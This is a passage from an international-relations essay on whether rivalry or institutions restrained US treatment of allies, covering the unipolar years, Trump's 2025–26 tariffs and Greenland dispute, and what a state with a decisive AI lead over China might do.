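He argues that this was no accident. A leading state without a rival can either withdraw or try to dominate. If it tries to dominate, it will probably clash with minor powers, which are too weak to deter it and have no other great power to protect them. Iraq had little hope of Soviet help in 1990, and by 2003 the Soviet Union no longer existed.

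In *Review of Unrest Assured*, Wohlforth (2012) admires the theory but calls the count a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He points out that the period was exceptionally peaceful by most other measures, such as a person's chance of dying in organised violence. He regards the American interventions as "permitted but not dictated by unipolarity". Washington had also fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam when it had a rival.

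The timing of the wars supports Wohlforth. By Monteiro's dates, the United States was at war in only two of the eleven years from 1990 to 2000, and in all eleven from 2001 to 2011. It had no peer in either period, so unipolarity alone cannot explain the change. Monteiro thinks the unipolar era is too short to test his theory properly.

The count is also poor evidence about restraint towards allies, because none of the four wars was against an ally. A state can fight its enemies often and still treat its allies well, though a war may lead it to override allies who object, as the United States did over Iraq, or to depend on them, as it did later in Afghanistan.

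### Ikenberry's case that unipolarity did not require unilateralism

Ikenberry wrote his 2003 article during the dispute over Iraq. He argued that the United States had been very strong when it proposed the League of Nations, founded the institutions of the 1940s and helped create the WTO, so strength alone does not make a state act unilaterally. Unipolarity gives the leading state more opportunities to act unilaterally, but it may also give it more reasons not to.

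He expected these reasons to differ by policy area. In trade, a large economy wants predictable access to many markets, and others can retaliate if it cheats. In arms control and the use of force, rules have always been weaker, and few states can punish the United States for ignoring them. This pattern fits Bush's first term quite well. His government withdrew the steel tariffs and helped start a new round of world trade talks, but it left the missile treaty and invaded Iraq.

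Ikenberry also distinguished the basic institutions of the postwar order from the growing number of separate treaties. The United States was party to roughly 150 multilateral treaties in 1950, 400 in 1980 and close to 600 in 2000, a net gain of about eight a year before 1980 and ten a year after. He concluded that Washington was joining treaties about as readily as before but was refusing more because other governments were proposing more. Newer treaties also gave it fewer of the vetoes and escape clauses that had made the older ones acceptable.

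These figures usefully correct lists that contain only refusals, but a minor technical agreement counts the same in them as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and they end before Bush took office. The distinction between basic institutions and separate treaties is also weak, because a government could do a great deal of damage without attacking NATO or the WTO itself, and so would not count as unilateralist. Ikenberry recognised that violating important rules could make other states doubt all of Washington's commitments.

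He predicted that elections and the burdens of acting alone would prevent a small group of officials from keeping the country on such a course for long, and events soon tested that prediction.

### The partial return to consultation

In February 2005, at the start of his second term, Bush visited European leaders in Brussels, and his government began to support European talks with Iran. In March it let the Security Council refer crimes in Darfur to the International Criminal Court, which it had opposed. In 2006 it restored some of the military aid it had withheld from the court's members. At NATO's 2008 summit in Bucharest, Bush wanted to put Ukraine and Georgia on a formal path to membership. Germany and France refused, and he accepted a vaguer promise that both would join one day.

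Europeans wondered whether the change was real. In The American Interest's *Alone in a Crowd* (2006), an adviser who had helped prepare a conciliatory speech by Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice recalls being asked this and avoiding the question, because answering would have conceded that the first term had been unilateralist. Kupchan and Trubowitz thought the government had adopted the new approach as a tactic, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were going badly and it was running out of alternatives.

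They may well be right about the motive, but the change still matters. Much American restraint in the Cold War was also tactical, since Washington consulted allies whose help it wanted. After 2005 it again wanted their help, including NATO troops in Afghanistan, even though it had no peer rival. A costly war could thus create some of the need for allies that the Soviet Union had once created.

Obama went further. In 2011 he obtained the Security Council's authorisation to use force in Libya and then handed command of the operation to NATO. He negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran alongside Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In the Paris climate agreement of the same year, each country set its own emissions target, which let Obama join without seeking the Senate's consent.

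Under Obama, consultation with partners recovered more than acceptance of binding rules. The United States remained outside the International Criminal Court and the landmine treaty, and the Senate still had not approved the nuclear test ban treaty. Skidmore regards Obama's failure to change this as support for his structural argument. But the recovery in consultation is evidence against any claim that a state without a rival must ignore its partners.

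### Why the ten-year delay matters

If the Soviet threat had directly restrained American power, that restraint should have weakened soon after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Instead, the United States accepted binding trade rulings in 1995, and the sharpest break from restraint came in 2001. Defenders of the threat explanation can argue that the effect was delayed, but if they allow a delay of any length, no evidence could count against their claim. They have to explain what caused the delay and what else should have happened in the meantime.

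One answer is that people took time to notice how strong the United States had become. Many experts in the early 1990s expected several great powers to emerge soon, and officials who believed this had a reason to keep their partners friendly. By 2000 the American economy had grown much faster than Europe's or Japan's, and Russia was weak.

Another explanation is that the habits of the Cold War faded as the people who had learned them retired. According to Kupchan and Trubowitz, almost 90 per cent of House members in 2007 had first won election in 1988 or later. They also report that the main American television networks cut airtime for international news by more than 65 per cent between 1989 and 2000. With voters paying less attention, politicians could treat foreign policy as another partisan issue.

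Both answers predict a gradual decline in restraint. American refusals to join treaties in the late 1990s fit this, but the sudden change in 2001 and the partial recovery after 2005 do not. Some measures of restraint also show no decline. In 2011 Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, told European allies that the American share of NATO's military spending had risen from about half during the Cold War to more than 75 per cent. Much of that money paid for wars outside Europe, but the United States was plainly still carrying more than its share.

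A better version of the argument is that losing the Soviet rival made American conduct more erratic rather than steadily worse. Waltz's remark that policy becomes capricious without a threat suggests this, as does Ikenberry's point about the views of a few officials. On this version, unipolarity made choices like invading Iraq and rejecting Kyoto easier without causing them, so a president's beliefs or the shock of an attack could change policy more than they could have in 1960. This would explain both the timing of the unilateralism and the later recovery.

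This version conflicts with Skidmore's, which expects presidents without a rival superpower to behave alike because they face the same pressures. This one expects them to differ more than Cold War presidents did. Each seems right about part of the record. The three presidents were much alike in the treaties they failed to ratify, which depended on the Senate. They differed most over war and diplomacy, where a president needs fewer people's consent.

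The WTO also offers some evidence of slower erosion. In May 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for a South Korean judge on the appeals body that had ruled against Bush's steel tariffs, complaining that the judge's decisions had gone beyond the WTO's rules.

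## Has a new rival brought restraint back?

If rivalry with the Soviet Union made the United States gentler with its allies, rivalry with China should have had a similar effect. The United States has named China as a leading competitor in its strategy documents since 2017, which gives about nine years of evidence. Washington consulted its allies widely for four of those years, then in the next two put tariffs on most of them and demanded territory from one.

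### How strong a rival is China?

In his first National Security Strategy, published in December 2017, President Trump named China and Russia as powers that wanted to weaken American influence. A month later the Pentagon made long-term competition with both countries its main priority, ahead of terrorism. President Biden ranked China above Russia in his 2022 strategy. Trachtenberg quotes Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, calling China "the most serious long-term challenge" to the rules-based order. In his December 2025 strategy, Trump put the Western Hemisphere first and treated China mainly as an economic competitor.

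The International Monetary Fund forecast in October 2025 that China would produce about $19.4 trillion that year at market exchange rates, or 63 per cent of America's $30.6 trillion. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy was about a third larger than America's. Even generous estimates put Soviet output below two thirds of America's. China also supplies about 15 per cent of the world's exported goods, against 8 per cent for the United States, according to *The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt, 2026).

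China is further behind in military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China spent $314 billion in 2024, compared with $997 billion for the United States. China's official budget for 2025 was lower, at about $250 billion. But soldiers and ships cost less in China, and most of its forces are in Asia, while American forces are spread around the world.

Which country leads in technology depends on the field. Walt writes that China controls the market for refined rare-earth elements, which American manufacturers need, and is becoming a leader in many sciences. It is also the closest competitor to the United States in artificial intelligence. But the most advanced computer chips come mostly from Taiwan and South Korea, and many of the machines that make them come from the Netherlands and Japan. So China is a stronger economic rival than the Soviet Union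 was, and America's partners can contribute a lot to competing with it.

### Consultation and its exceptions, 2017 to 2024

Trump's first government put heavy pressure on allies despite the rivalry. In 2018 it imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium from Canada, Japan and the European Union, citing national security. In 2019 it asked South Korea for about $5 billion a year towards the cost of American troops, roughly five times what the country was paying, and South Korea refused. It also blocked every new appointment to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Still, Walt thinks the exploitation of allies in those years was limited because experienced advisers, such as defence secretary James Mattis, held Trump back.

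Biden consulted allies much more. He replaced the tariffs on European steel with quotas that let most of it in duty-free. His officials shared intelligence with allies before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and then worked out sanctions with European governments and Japan. In August 2023 he brought the leaders of Japan and South Korea to Camp David, where the three governments promised to consult one another about regional threats. In the 1950s the United States had dealt with the two countries separately.

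Competition with China gave Washington a direct reason to bargain with its allies. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China without waiting for them. But Dutch and Japanese firms made some of the key machines, so the controls could not work for long unless the Netherlands and Japan joined in. Both adopted similar restrictions in 2023 after months of talks. As in the 1950 dispute over German rearmament, Washington bargained because it needed something only its allies could provide.

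But the same rivalry hurt some allies. In September 2021, under a pact called AUKUS, the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and Australia cancelled an order for twelve submarines from France. France recalled its ambassador from Washington. Biden admitted the handling had been "clumsy", but he kept the pact. As at Suez, a loyal ally lost out because the United States saw a greater advantage elsewhere.

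American subsidies had similar effects. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered buyers of electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500, but only for cars assembled in North America, and it penalised Chinese batteries. South Korea and the European Union complained that their carmakers would lose customers. Washington then exempted leased cars from these conditions, and the allies recovered part of what they had lost.

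The Biden years fit the threat explanation in one important respect, because Washington worked mostly through small groups of its most useful allies rather than through broad rules that included China. Biden's officials also kept blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which could have ruled on China's conduct as well as America's. It is less clear that China was the reason Biden consulted allies, because he had supported American alliances throughout his long career and Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave him another reason to value them.

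### Tariffs on allies since 2025

Soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told the Munich Security Conference that Russia and China worried him less than Europe's retreat from its own values. Trachtenberg recounts that Friedrich Merz, soon to be Germany's chancellor, spoke of an "epochal rupture".

In April Trump announced tariffs on almost every country. European Union leaders accepted a one-sided trade deal in July. Walt attributes this to their hope that Trump would keep supporting Ukraine. Japan and South Korea obtained lower rates by promising large investments in the United States, though the payments will take many years and may never fully arrive.

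The Supreme Court then struck down many of the duties in February 2026, and federal courts cut back the tariff programme twice that year, according to Almazora's *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (2026). The administration turned to a different law. On 25 November, after an eight-month investigation, it proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners that it accused of having too much industrial capacity. The table gives the rates from The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026). They apply while each partner's trade agreement or truce with Washington holds, or if current talks succeed.

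| Trading partner | Proposed rate | Relationship with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20 per cent, on top of about 25 per cent from Trump's first term | Rival |
| Vietnam | 20 per cent | No alliance |
| Thailand | 18 per cent | Treaty ally |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Bangladesh | 18 per cent | No alliance |
| India | 17 per cent | No alliance |
| European Union | 15 per cent, including existing duties | Most members belong to NATO |
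| Japan, South Korea | 15 per cent, including existing duties | Treaty allies |
| Taiwan | 15 per cent, including existing duties | Informal security partner |
| Switzerland | 15 per cent, including existing duties | Neutral |
| Singapore | 10 per cent | Security partner without a defence treaty |

China would pay the highest tariffs, but allies would get little or no discount. Switzerland would pay the same rate as Japan, and Singapore would pay less than Thailand. The rates seem to follow trade balances and earlier bargains more than military ties. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, argues that the tariffs will hurt American efforts to reduce global excess capacity. A government that wanted help against Chinese overproduction would have good reason not to punish Europe, Japan and South Korea for overproduction too.

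The agreements have not ended the threats either. Ventura (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Unveils New Tariffs for China, the European Union, and More* that the European rate could rise to 20 per cent if Washington decides that the European Union has not honoured its deal. American duties on steel and aluminium had reached 50 per cent by 1 December, and Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) left open whether Europe would retaliate.

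### Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO member. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries, including Denmark and Germany, with tariffs of 10 per cent from 1 February and 25 per cent from 1 June. The tariffs would last until he had a deal for the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland" (The Washington Times, 2026). He also refused to rule out taking the island by force.

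This time the Europeans resisted. They called emergency meetings, and President Macron of France wanted to use the European Union's anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows the Union to restrict trade and investment in response to economic pressure (Euronews, 2026). According to DW (2026), the Europeans said they would suspend approval of the 2025 trade deal, and Trump dropped the tariffs hours later. He had ruled out force earlier that day in a speech at Davos. Share prices had fallen sharply the day before (Fortune, 2026), so investors may have influenced his retreat as much as governments did. The two influences are hard to separate, because investors were worried partly about a trade war.

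After months of negotiation, Trump and the leaders of Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement in September. Denmark's parliament approved it by 109 votes to 0 on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026). The agreement lets the United States expand its existing base and set up new defence areas in the south and east of the island, and only NATO members may build military installations there. Greenland remains under Danish control and keeps its right to self-determination.

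Trump announced that the deal gave him "permanent control over security" in Greenland, while the Danes and Greenlanders said they had given up no sovereignty. Trump did retreat from annexation, but Denmark made concessions in return for recognition of the sovereignty it already had. The United States could probably have obtained many of the same military rights by asking, since the deal builds on a 1951 agreement that already allowed American bases. Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, a political scientist quoted in Chronicle.lu's *Denmark Ratifies Trump Deal Over Greenland, Hoping to End Conflict* (2026), expects the United States to use the deal to demand more influence over decisions there.

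### Troops in Europe

In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and most European allies gave them little support. Trump threatened to leave NATO. When Merz said that Iran's leaders had humiliated the United States, Trump announced that 5,000 troops would leave Germany. The Pentagon cancelled a brigade's deployment to Poland, but Trump immediately reversed the decision. Stewart (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Pentagon's NATO review preparing troop options for Hegseth by November 6* that Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, began a six-month review in June of the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe, and that allies feared it would punish governments that had not backed the war.

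By November the European allies expected the United States to withdraw about 5,000 troops instead of the 25,000 they had feared. Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) credit this to higher European defence spending. In July, Friedman and Graefrath's *Misguided and Misunderstood* (2026) had predicted that little would change. They describe Trump's policy as an "extortive exchange" in which he keeps American troops in Europe in return for spending pledges that he can celebrate. They object because they want the combat troops withdrawn politely and on a schedule, however much the Europeans spend.

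Dulles and Kennedy also threatened to withdraw American protection, but as part of a plan to hold the alliance together against Moscow. Walt doubts that the recent threats are meant to strengthen the allies, because tariffs make it harder for them to pay for their own defence.

### Walt's three phases

Walt links American conduct to the distribution of power in three periods. During the Cold War the United States was a "benevolent hegemon" towards its close allies in Europe and Asia, because its leaders believed that containing the Soviet Union depended on their well-being. It sometimes pressured them harshly, as over Suez in 1956 and the dollar in 1971. But it helped them recover, mostly followed the rules it had made, and gave weaker states a voice in decisions.

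Under unipolarity, the United States became careless. Without a strong opponent, American officials ignored other states' concerns, fought costly wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and pushed China and Russia together. Walt thinks these officials meant to harm only declared adversaries, not partners. The third phase is Trump's, in what Walt calls "today's lopsided multipolarity", a world of several great powers in which the United States and China are far ahead of the rest.

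Walt calls the United States in this phase a predatory hegemon, a dominant state that tries to gain more than the other side from every dealing, with allies as much as with rivals. It prefers a deal that harms its partner to one that benefits both sides but benefits the partner more. It links military protection to economic demands, distrusts rules that might limit it, and expects public displays of deference. Walt's examples include the gold crown that South Korea's president gave Trump. Weaker states tolerate this treatment if they depend heavily on the dominant state's market or need its protection from a worse threat.

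Walt expects the strategy to fail, mainly because other countries now have alternatives. Canada aims to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, and its prime minister visited Beijing in January 2026. The European Union has signed trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur. Threats to withdraw protection also lose their effect, because allies will stop believing Trump if he never carries them out, and if he does, he loses the leverage that protection gave him. Separate deals with dozens of governments are hard to monitor, so those governments can promise concessions and not deliver them. Walt expects the United States to become poorer, less secure and less influential, but he does not expect a grand coalition against it, because he thinks it is too strong and too well placed.

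Walt is a realist, yet he does not blame the third phase on the distribution of power. He calls predatory hegemony "exactly the wrong way to act" in a world of several great powers, and traces it to Trump's transactional view of every relationship and his belief that American leverage is enormous and lasting. In Walt's account, the international structure gives a government reasons to behave well, and a government that ignores them eventually suffers for it, but nothing in the structure forces it to comply. Waltz held a similar view, but many people who cite the Soviet threat write as if a rival were enough by itself to restrain American power.

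Walt's phases oversimplify the record. Some of the harm of the unipolar years was aimed at partners, as when Washington threatened Japan with tariffs in 1995. The essay also moves from unipolarity to Trump with almost nothing on Biden, who faced the same rival as Trump but treated allies much better. Biden's record strengthens Walt's point, because it shows that the structure left room for both kinds of policy.

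### Defending the threat explanation

A supporter of the threat explanation can argue that China does not threaten Europe as the Soviet Union did. China has no army near Europe, and Russia, which does, has an economy barely a tenth the size of China's. If this is why Europe fared badly, Asian allies should have fared clearly better, because they are more useful against China. Trump has claimed no territory from Japan or South Korea, but he has imposed the same tariffs on them as on the European Union and demanded huge investments from them. He has also suggested that he might not help to defend Taiwan. The argument therefore explains part of the difference between regions, but little of the change between 2024 and 2025.

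A better defence is that the allies' exit option is weak. Denmark and Japan can hardly join China's camp, and the war in Ukraine reduced the Europeans' leverage by making them more dependent on American protection. The outcomes since 2025 fit this quite well. The Europeans gave way over trade when they feared for Ukraine, but held out over Greenland, where they could threaten a trade deal that Trump valued. China could do more damage than any ally, and Trump suspended his trade war with it. The United States has treated its rival more carefully than its allies because it is responding to leverage, which rivalry with China does not automatically give those allies.

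Leaders must also see that they need allies. In April 2025 Trump compared the United States to a "big, beautiful department store" that everybody wanted a piece of, which suggests he did not think the country needed help. He may not have seen China mainly as a rival either. In November 2026 he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three issued a peace declaration that did not mention the war in Ukraine. The meeting raised new doubts among American allies about his closeness to both men, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Roosevelt's plan for four policemen had a similar flaw for smaller countries, since great powers that get along can settle matters without them.

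This last defence is probably correct, but it weakens the threat explanation considerably. If a rival restrains only those presidents who already believe that allies matter, much of the restraint comes from the belief. Soviet power may have seemed sufficient because every president from Truman to Reagan shared that belief, though the Soviet danger was one reason they held it. Supporters could also say that punishment takes time and that the United States will return to restraint once it has suffered the consequences of its mistakes. They may be right, but after nine years they should say how long a delay would count against their explanation.

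### What the institutions did

NATO, the WTO and the alliances with Japan and South Korea were all in place in January 2025, and they did not prevent any of this. The WTO is the clearest failure of binding. It had helped end George W. Bush's steel tariffs in 2003, but by 2025 it had no working appeals body because three American administrations had blocked appointments. Ikenberry expected institutions to become harder to leave with age, but Washington disabled the WTO without leaving it.

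Schweller's test of whether institutions slowly change a state's conduct is easier to apply now than in the 1990s. The United States has clearly declined relative to China since 2000, and it has departed from the norms of its own alliances and trade rules more often and more seriously. That counts against Jervis's defence of institutions, at least for the leading state. It is also a problem for Ikenberry's argument, because a president who thinks American leverage will last has no reason to prepare for decline.

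Institutions among the weaker states did better. Trump prefers to bargain with countries one at a time, but the European Union negotiates trade as a bloc, so a threat against some of its members put a deal with all 27 at risk. Denmark alone could not have deterred him this way. Although the Union does not bind the United States, it gives Washington more to lose by bullying one member, as NATO sometimes did during the Cold War.

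Courts and legislators have also limited the president, though less than allies might hope. The Supreme Court's ruling removed many of the tariffs, but the administration began replacing them under another law. Congress has done more to keep presidents from abandoning allies. In December 2023 it barred any president from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Two years later it restricted cuts that would leave fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days, unless the Pentagon certifies that the cut serves American interests and that it has consulted the allies. Cutting 5,000 of the roughly 80,000 troops there would leave the force close to that threshold.

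## What follows for a state that leads in AI without a rival?

Advanced AI might one day give a single state a larger lead over everyone else than the United States had in 1945. The Cold War record suggests a worrying argument about how such a state would behave:

1. Rivalry with the Soviet Union caused American restraint.
2. A state with a decisive lead in AI would have no peer rival.
3. Such a state would therefore have little reason to restrain itself.

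This argument extrapolates from one country's history, and writers on AI strategy usually have similar worries for other reasons. Its first step is too strong. Washington cancelled most of Britain's wartime debt before the Soviet Union became its rival, accepted binding trade rulings after the Soviet Union collapsed, and has put tariffs on its allies while competing with China. The third step would not follow even if the first were true, because a state that loses one reason for restraint may have others. It is safer to say that rivalry made Washington careful with allies whose willing help it needed, and that a state without a rival would lack this reason for restraint.

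### How far behind is China?

China trails the United States in AI by roughly six to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that every frontier model from 2023 to early 2026 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In July 2026, CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December. In the spring, it had judged another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind.

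Other measures suggest a much smaller gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. The Next Web (2026) reports a similar figure from Stanford University's AI Index, based on Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. In March the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. That percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero, but a 39-point lead on such a scale means that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

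The gap looks larger on harder tasks. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis on 8 December, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month. It was four points in January, but part of the increase since then comes from a change to the index, which now gives more weight to long, complex tasks.

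Opinions about America's lead in AI have changed quickly. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in one kind of coding test. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest models at cyber tasks. In September Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quoted an expert who called the gap "narrow and fragile". By late November Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was warning that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of American export controls.

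The United States leads in AI, but China is close behind and is a peer rival in most other respects. The second step of the argument therefore describes a possible future.

### From better models to more power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He argues that a project only a few months ahead could gain one if AI improved fast enough, because it might finish the critical stage before anyone else reached it. A six-month lead therefore matters more when AI improves faster. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Chinese models are fewer months behind than they were, but adds that "the months are denser now".

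AI may also widen the lead by speeding up AI research. Huxiu reports that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, now leads 26 per cent of the company's research, up from less than 1 per cent.

A state can lead in AI models without leading in power. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. China also has several hundred nuclear warheads. To ignore them, a leading state would have to find and destroy China's missiles and submarines before they could fire, or shoot down nearly everything they launched. AI might eventually make this possible, but the state would first have to build the sensors and weapons, which takes longer than training a model.

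Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offer one answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for an AI monopoly, first by spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by attacking data centres. They call this deterrent "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, no state may ever gain a decisive lead. But sabotage only works if the rival notices the danger in time, and progress inside a few secure buildings could be fast and hard to see. Fear of sabotage would also do little to protect allies, since it would discourage the leader from seeking a monopoly but not from bullying them.

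### The atomic monopoly

The nearest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It made few demands with them. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped in September 1945 that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, but they conceded almost nothing. As far as the record shows, Washington never threatened to use the bomb unless Soviet troops left Eastern Europe. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air. He also sent about 60 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Some people wanted him to go much further, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

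Washington also made a conditional offer to give up its atomic monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, beginning with uranium mining. The authority would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would hand over its bombs only once this system was working.

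Five days later, the Soviet government proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterward. Its proposal also kept the veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

Stalin probably would have refused any plan that stopped him from building a bomb, since he had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945. But a less suspicious leader might also have refused this one. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after handing them over, the Americans would have known how to make more. Most members of the United Nations also sided with Washington, so a system without vetoes looked safer to Americans than to Russians.

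This history can support either side. In favour of restraint, the United States had a terrible new weapon and did not use it to dictate to the world. Truman also had moral doubts about the bomb, telling advisers in July 1948 that it was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children.

The American atomic monopoly was never a decisive advantage. A military committee estimated in May 1949 that the planned atomic attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity without forcing a surrender, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. American officials also knew that the monopoly would end, though their guesses of when ranged from a few years to about twenty. The Soviet Union was already a rival for most of this time, so these years cannot show what a state with no rival would do.

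Washington was less restrained towards Britain, which it had shut out of atomic cooperation in 1946. But even with a monopoly on atomic weapons, it had to bargain for more uranium from the Belgian Congo, to which Britain had a claim. This was part of the reason it agreed in January 1948 to share some technical information with Britain again.

### What the leader would still need

Advanced chips now give America's partners similar leverage. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. American companies are also planning large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which has plentiful energy and money, and want foreign customers to help pay for their investments. But the partners also depend on America. ASML's most advanced machines need a light source designed in San Diego, and Taiwan, the main source of the chips, relies on American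 arms.

A decisive lead in AI might reduce the leader's need for allies. If AI could design factories and run them with robots, the leader could make its own chips and machines after some years. In the earlier invented example, the leading state lost 10 a year when an offended ally cooperated less, or 90 in today's terms. If AI cut the yearly loss to 2, the total would fall to 18. Institutions that increased the loss by a fifth would then add less than 4, and the state would profit from exploiting its ally whenever it gained more than about 22.

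Weaker states can also look for another supplier. Many Chinese companies release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. By 2026 the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two recent open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Open-weight models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work, according to an executive quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Washington cannot take back a model that a foreign government has already copied. China may in time supply the rest of the technology too. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a congressional committee that China is developing everything from chips to applications.

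This exit option exists today, but it would be much less useful against a state with a decisive lead. A government could accept an older model for office work, but not for defense against an attack by the newest one.

The table compares the atomic monopoly with the present American lead in AI and with a decisive one. The last column is speculative.

| | Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | American AI lead, late 2026 | A decisive AI lead |
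|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader needs from others | Uranium, air bases and European armies | Chips, chipmaking machines, energy and customers | Perhaps little, after some years |
| Whether others can do without the leader | Britain and the Soviet Union could build their own bombs | Yes for much ordinary work, with open-weight models | Only with much weaker systems |
| How others can retaliate | The Soviet army could invade Western Europe | Trade measures, export limits, sabotage and nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons, unless AI could defeat them |
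| How long the lead seems likely to last | A few years to about twenty | Uncertain; the gap is several months | Possibly for ever |

### If the lead never ends

The institutional explanation might seem to offer more hope than the threat explanation, because a leading state that expects to decline has a reason to accept shared rules even without a rival. But this reason depends on how long the state thinks its lead will last. Suppose that following the rules costs it 5 a year while it leads, and that the same rules would save it 15 a year once it had lost the lead. If the lead lasts N years and the state values each year at 90 per cent of the year before, then in today's terms

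cost = 5 × (1 − 0.9^N) / 0.1 and benefit = 15 × 0.9^N / 0.1.

The benefit exceeds the cost if the lead lasts 13 years or less. At 14 years, the cost is 38.6 and the benefit is 34.3. If the lead never ends, the cost is 50 and the benefit is zero.

A state with a permanent lead would have no rival to compete with and no decline to prepare for. Those are the main motives for restraint in the two explanations, so both predict that it would be weak. In Ikenberry's account, the leader accepts a binding settlement to trade gains now for gains later. A permanent leader could take both, so it would have little reason to make that trade, even though Ikenberry argues that a larger gap in power makes a settlement easier to reach. AI might also make domination cheaper by automating the surveillance and weapons used to occupy rich democracies.

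No government could be certain that its lead was permanent, and that doubt would preserve some of its motive for restraint. The United States has plenty of reason for doubt now. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calling China the country most likely to overtake America in AI.

Yet some proposals aim at a lasting lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei favours a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority while sharing its benefits with a growing number of countries. Adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing in return for the same benefits. Amodei hopes this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand.

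Amodei compares sharing AI's benefits to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. The Baruch Plan seems a closer precedent for his offer to adversaries, since both would require a rival to stop competing while the other side was ahead. His phrase "eternal 1991" also has a drawback he may not have intended, because the United States treated its partners more erratically after 1991 than before. It did so while many people still expected new rivals to emerge, which nobody would expect in an eternal 1991. Amodei's coalition would protect its members from autocracies, but they would still need some protection from its strongest member.

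### What might still restrain the leader

A democracy that led in AI would still be subject to its own laws and elections. American courts have struck down tariffs on allies, and Congress has made it harder for a president to leave NATO. But foreigners do not vote in American elections, and Congress can repeal its own laws. AI could also weaken domestic checks. A president who wanted to use force against an ally today would need the cooperation of thousands of officers and officials, some of whom might refuse. Amodei worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government could get around the usual safeguards.

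The leading state's values could matter more than they did in the Cold War, because less would stop it from acting on them. Bostrom points out that advanced AI could create so much wealth that the leader could make everyone else rich and hardly notice the expense, which is a good reason to expect generosity from a leader with even modest goodwill. But it could share its wealth without consulting anyone, so its partners could become rich while losing all influence over how it used its power. They would also depend on its goodwill lasting through every change of government.

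The best hope of restraining such a state is probably a commitment made before anyone has won. Bostrom argues that rivals should agree to share the benefits while each still risks losing. A state that thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning has good reason to insure itself against the other 40 per cent, but it no longer has that reason once it has won.

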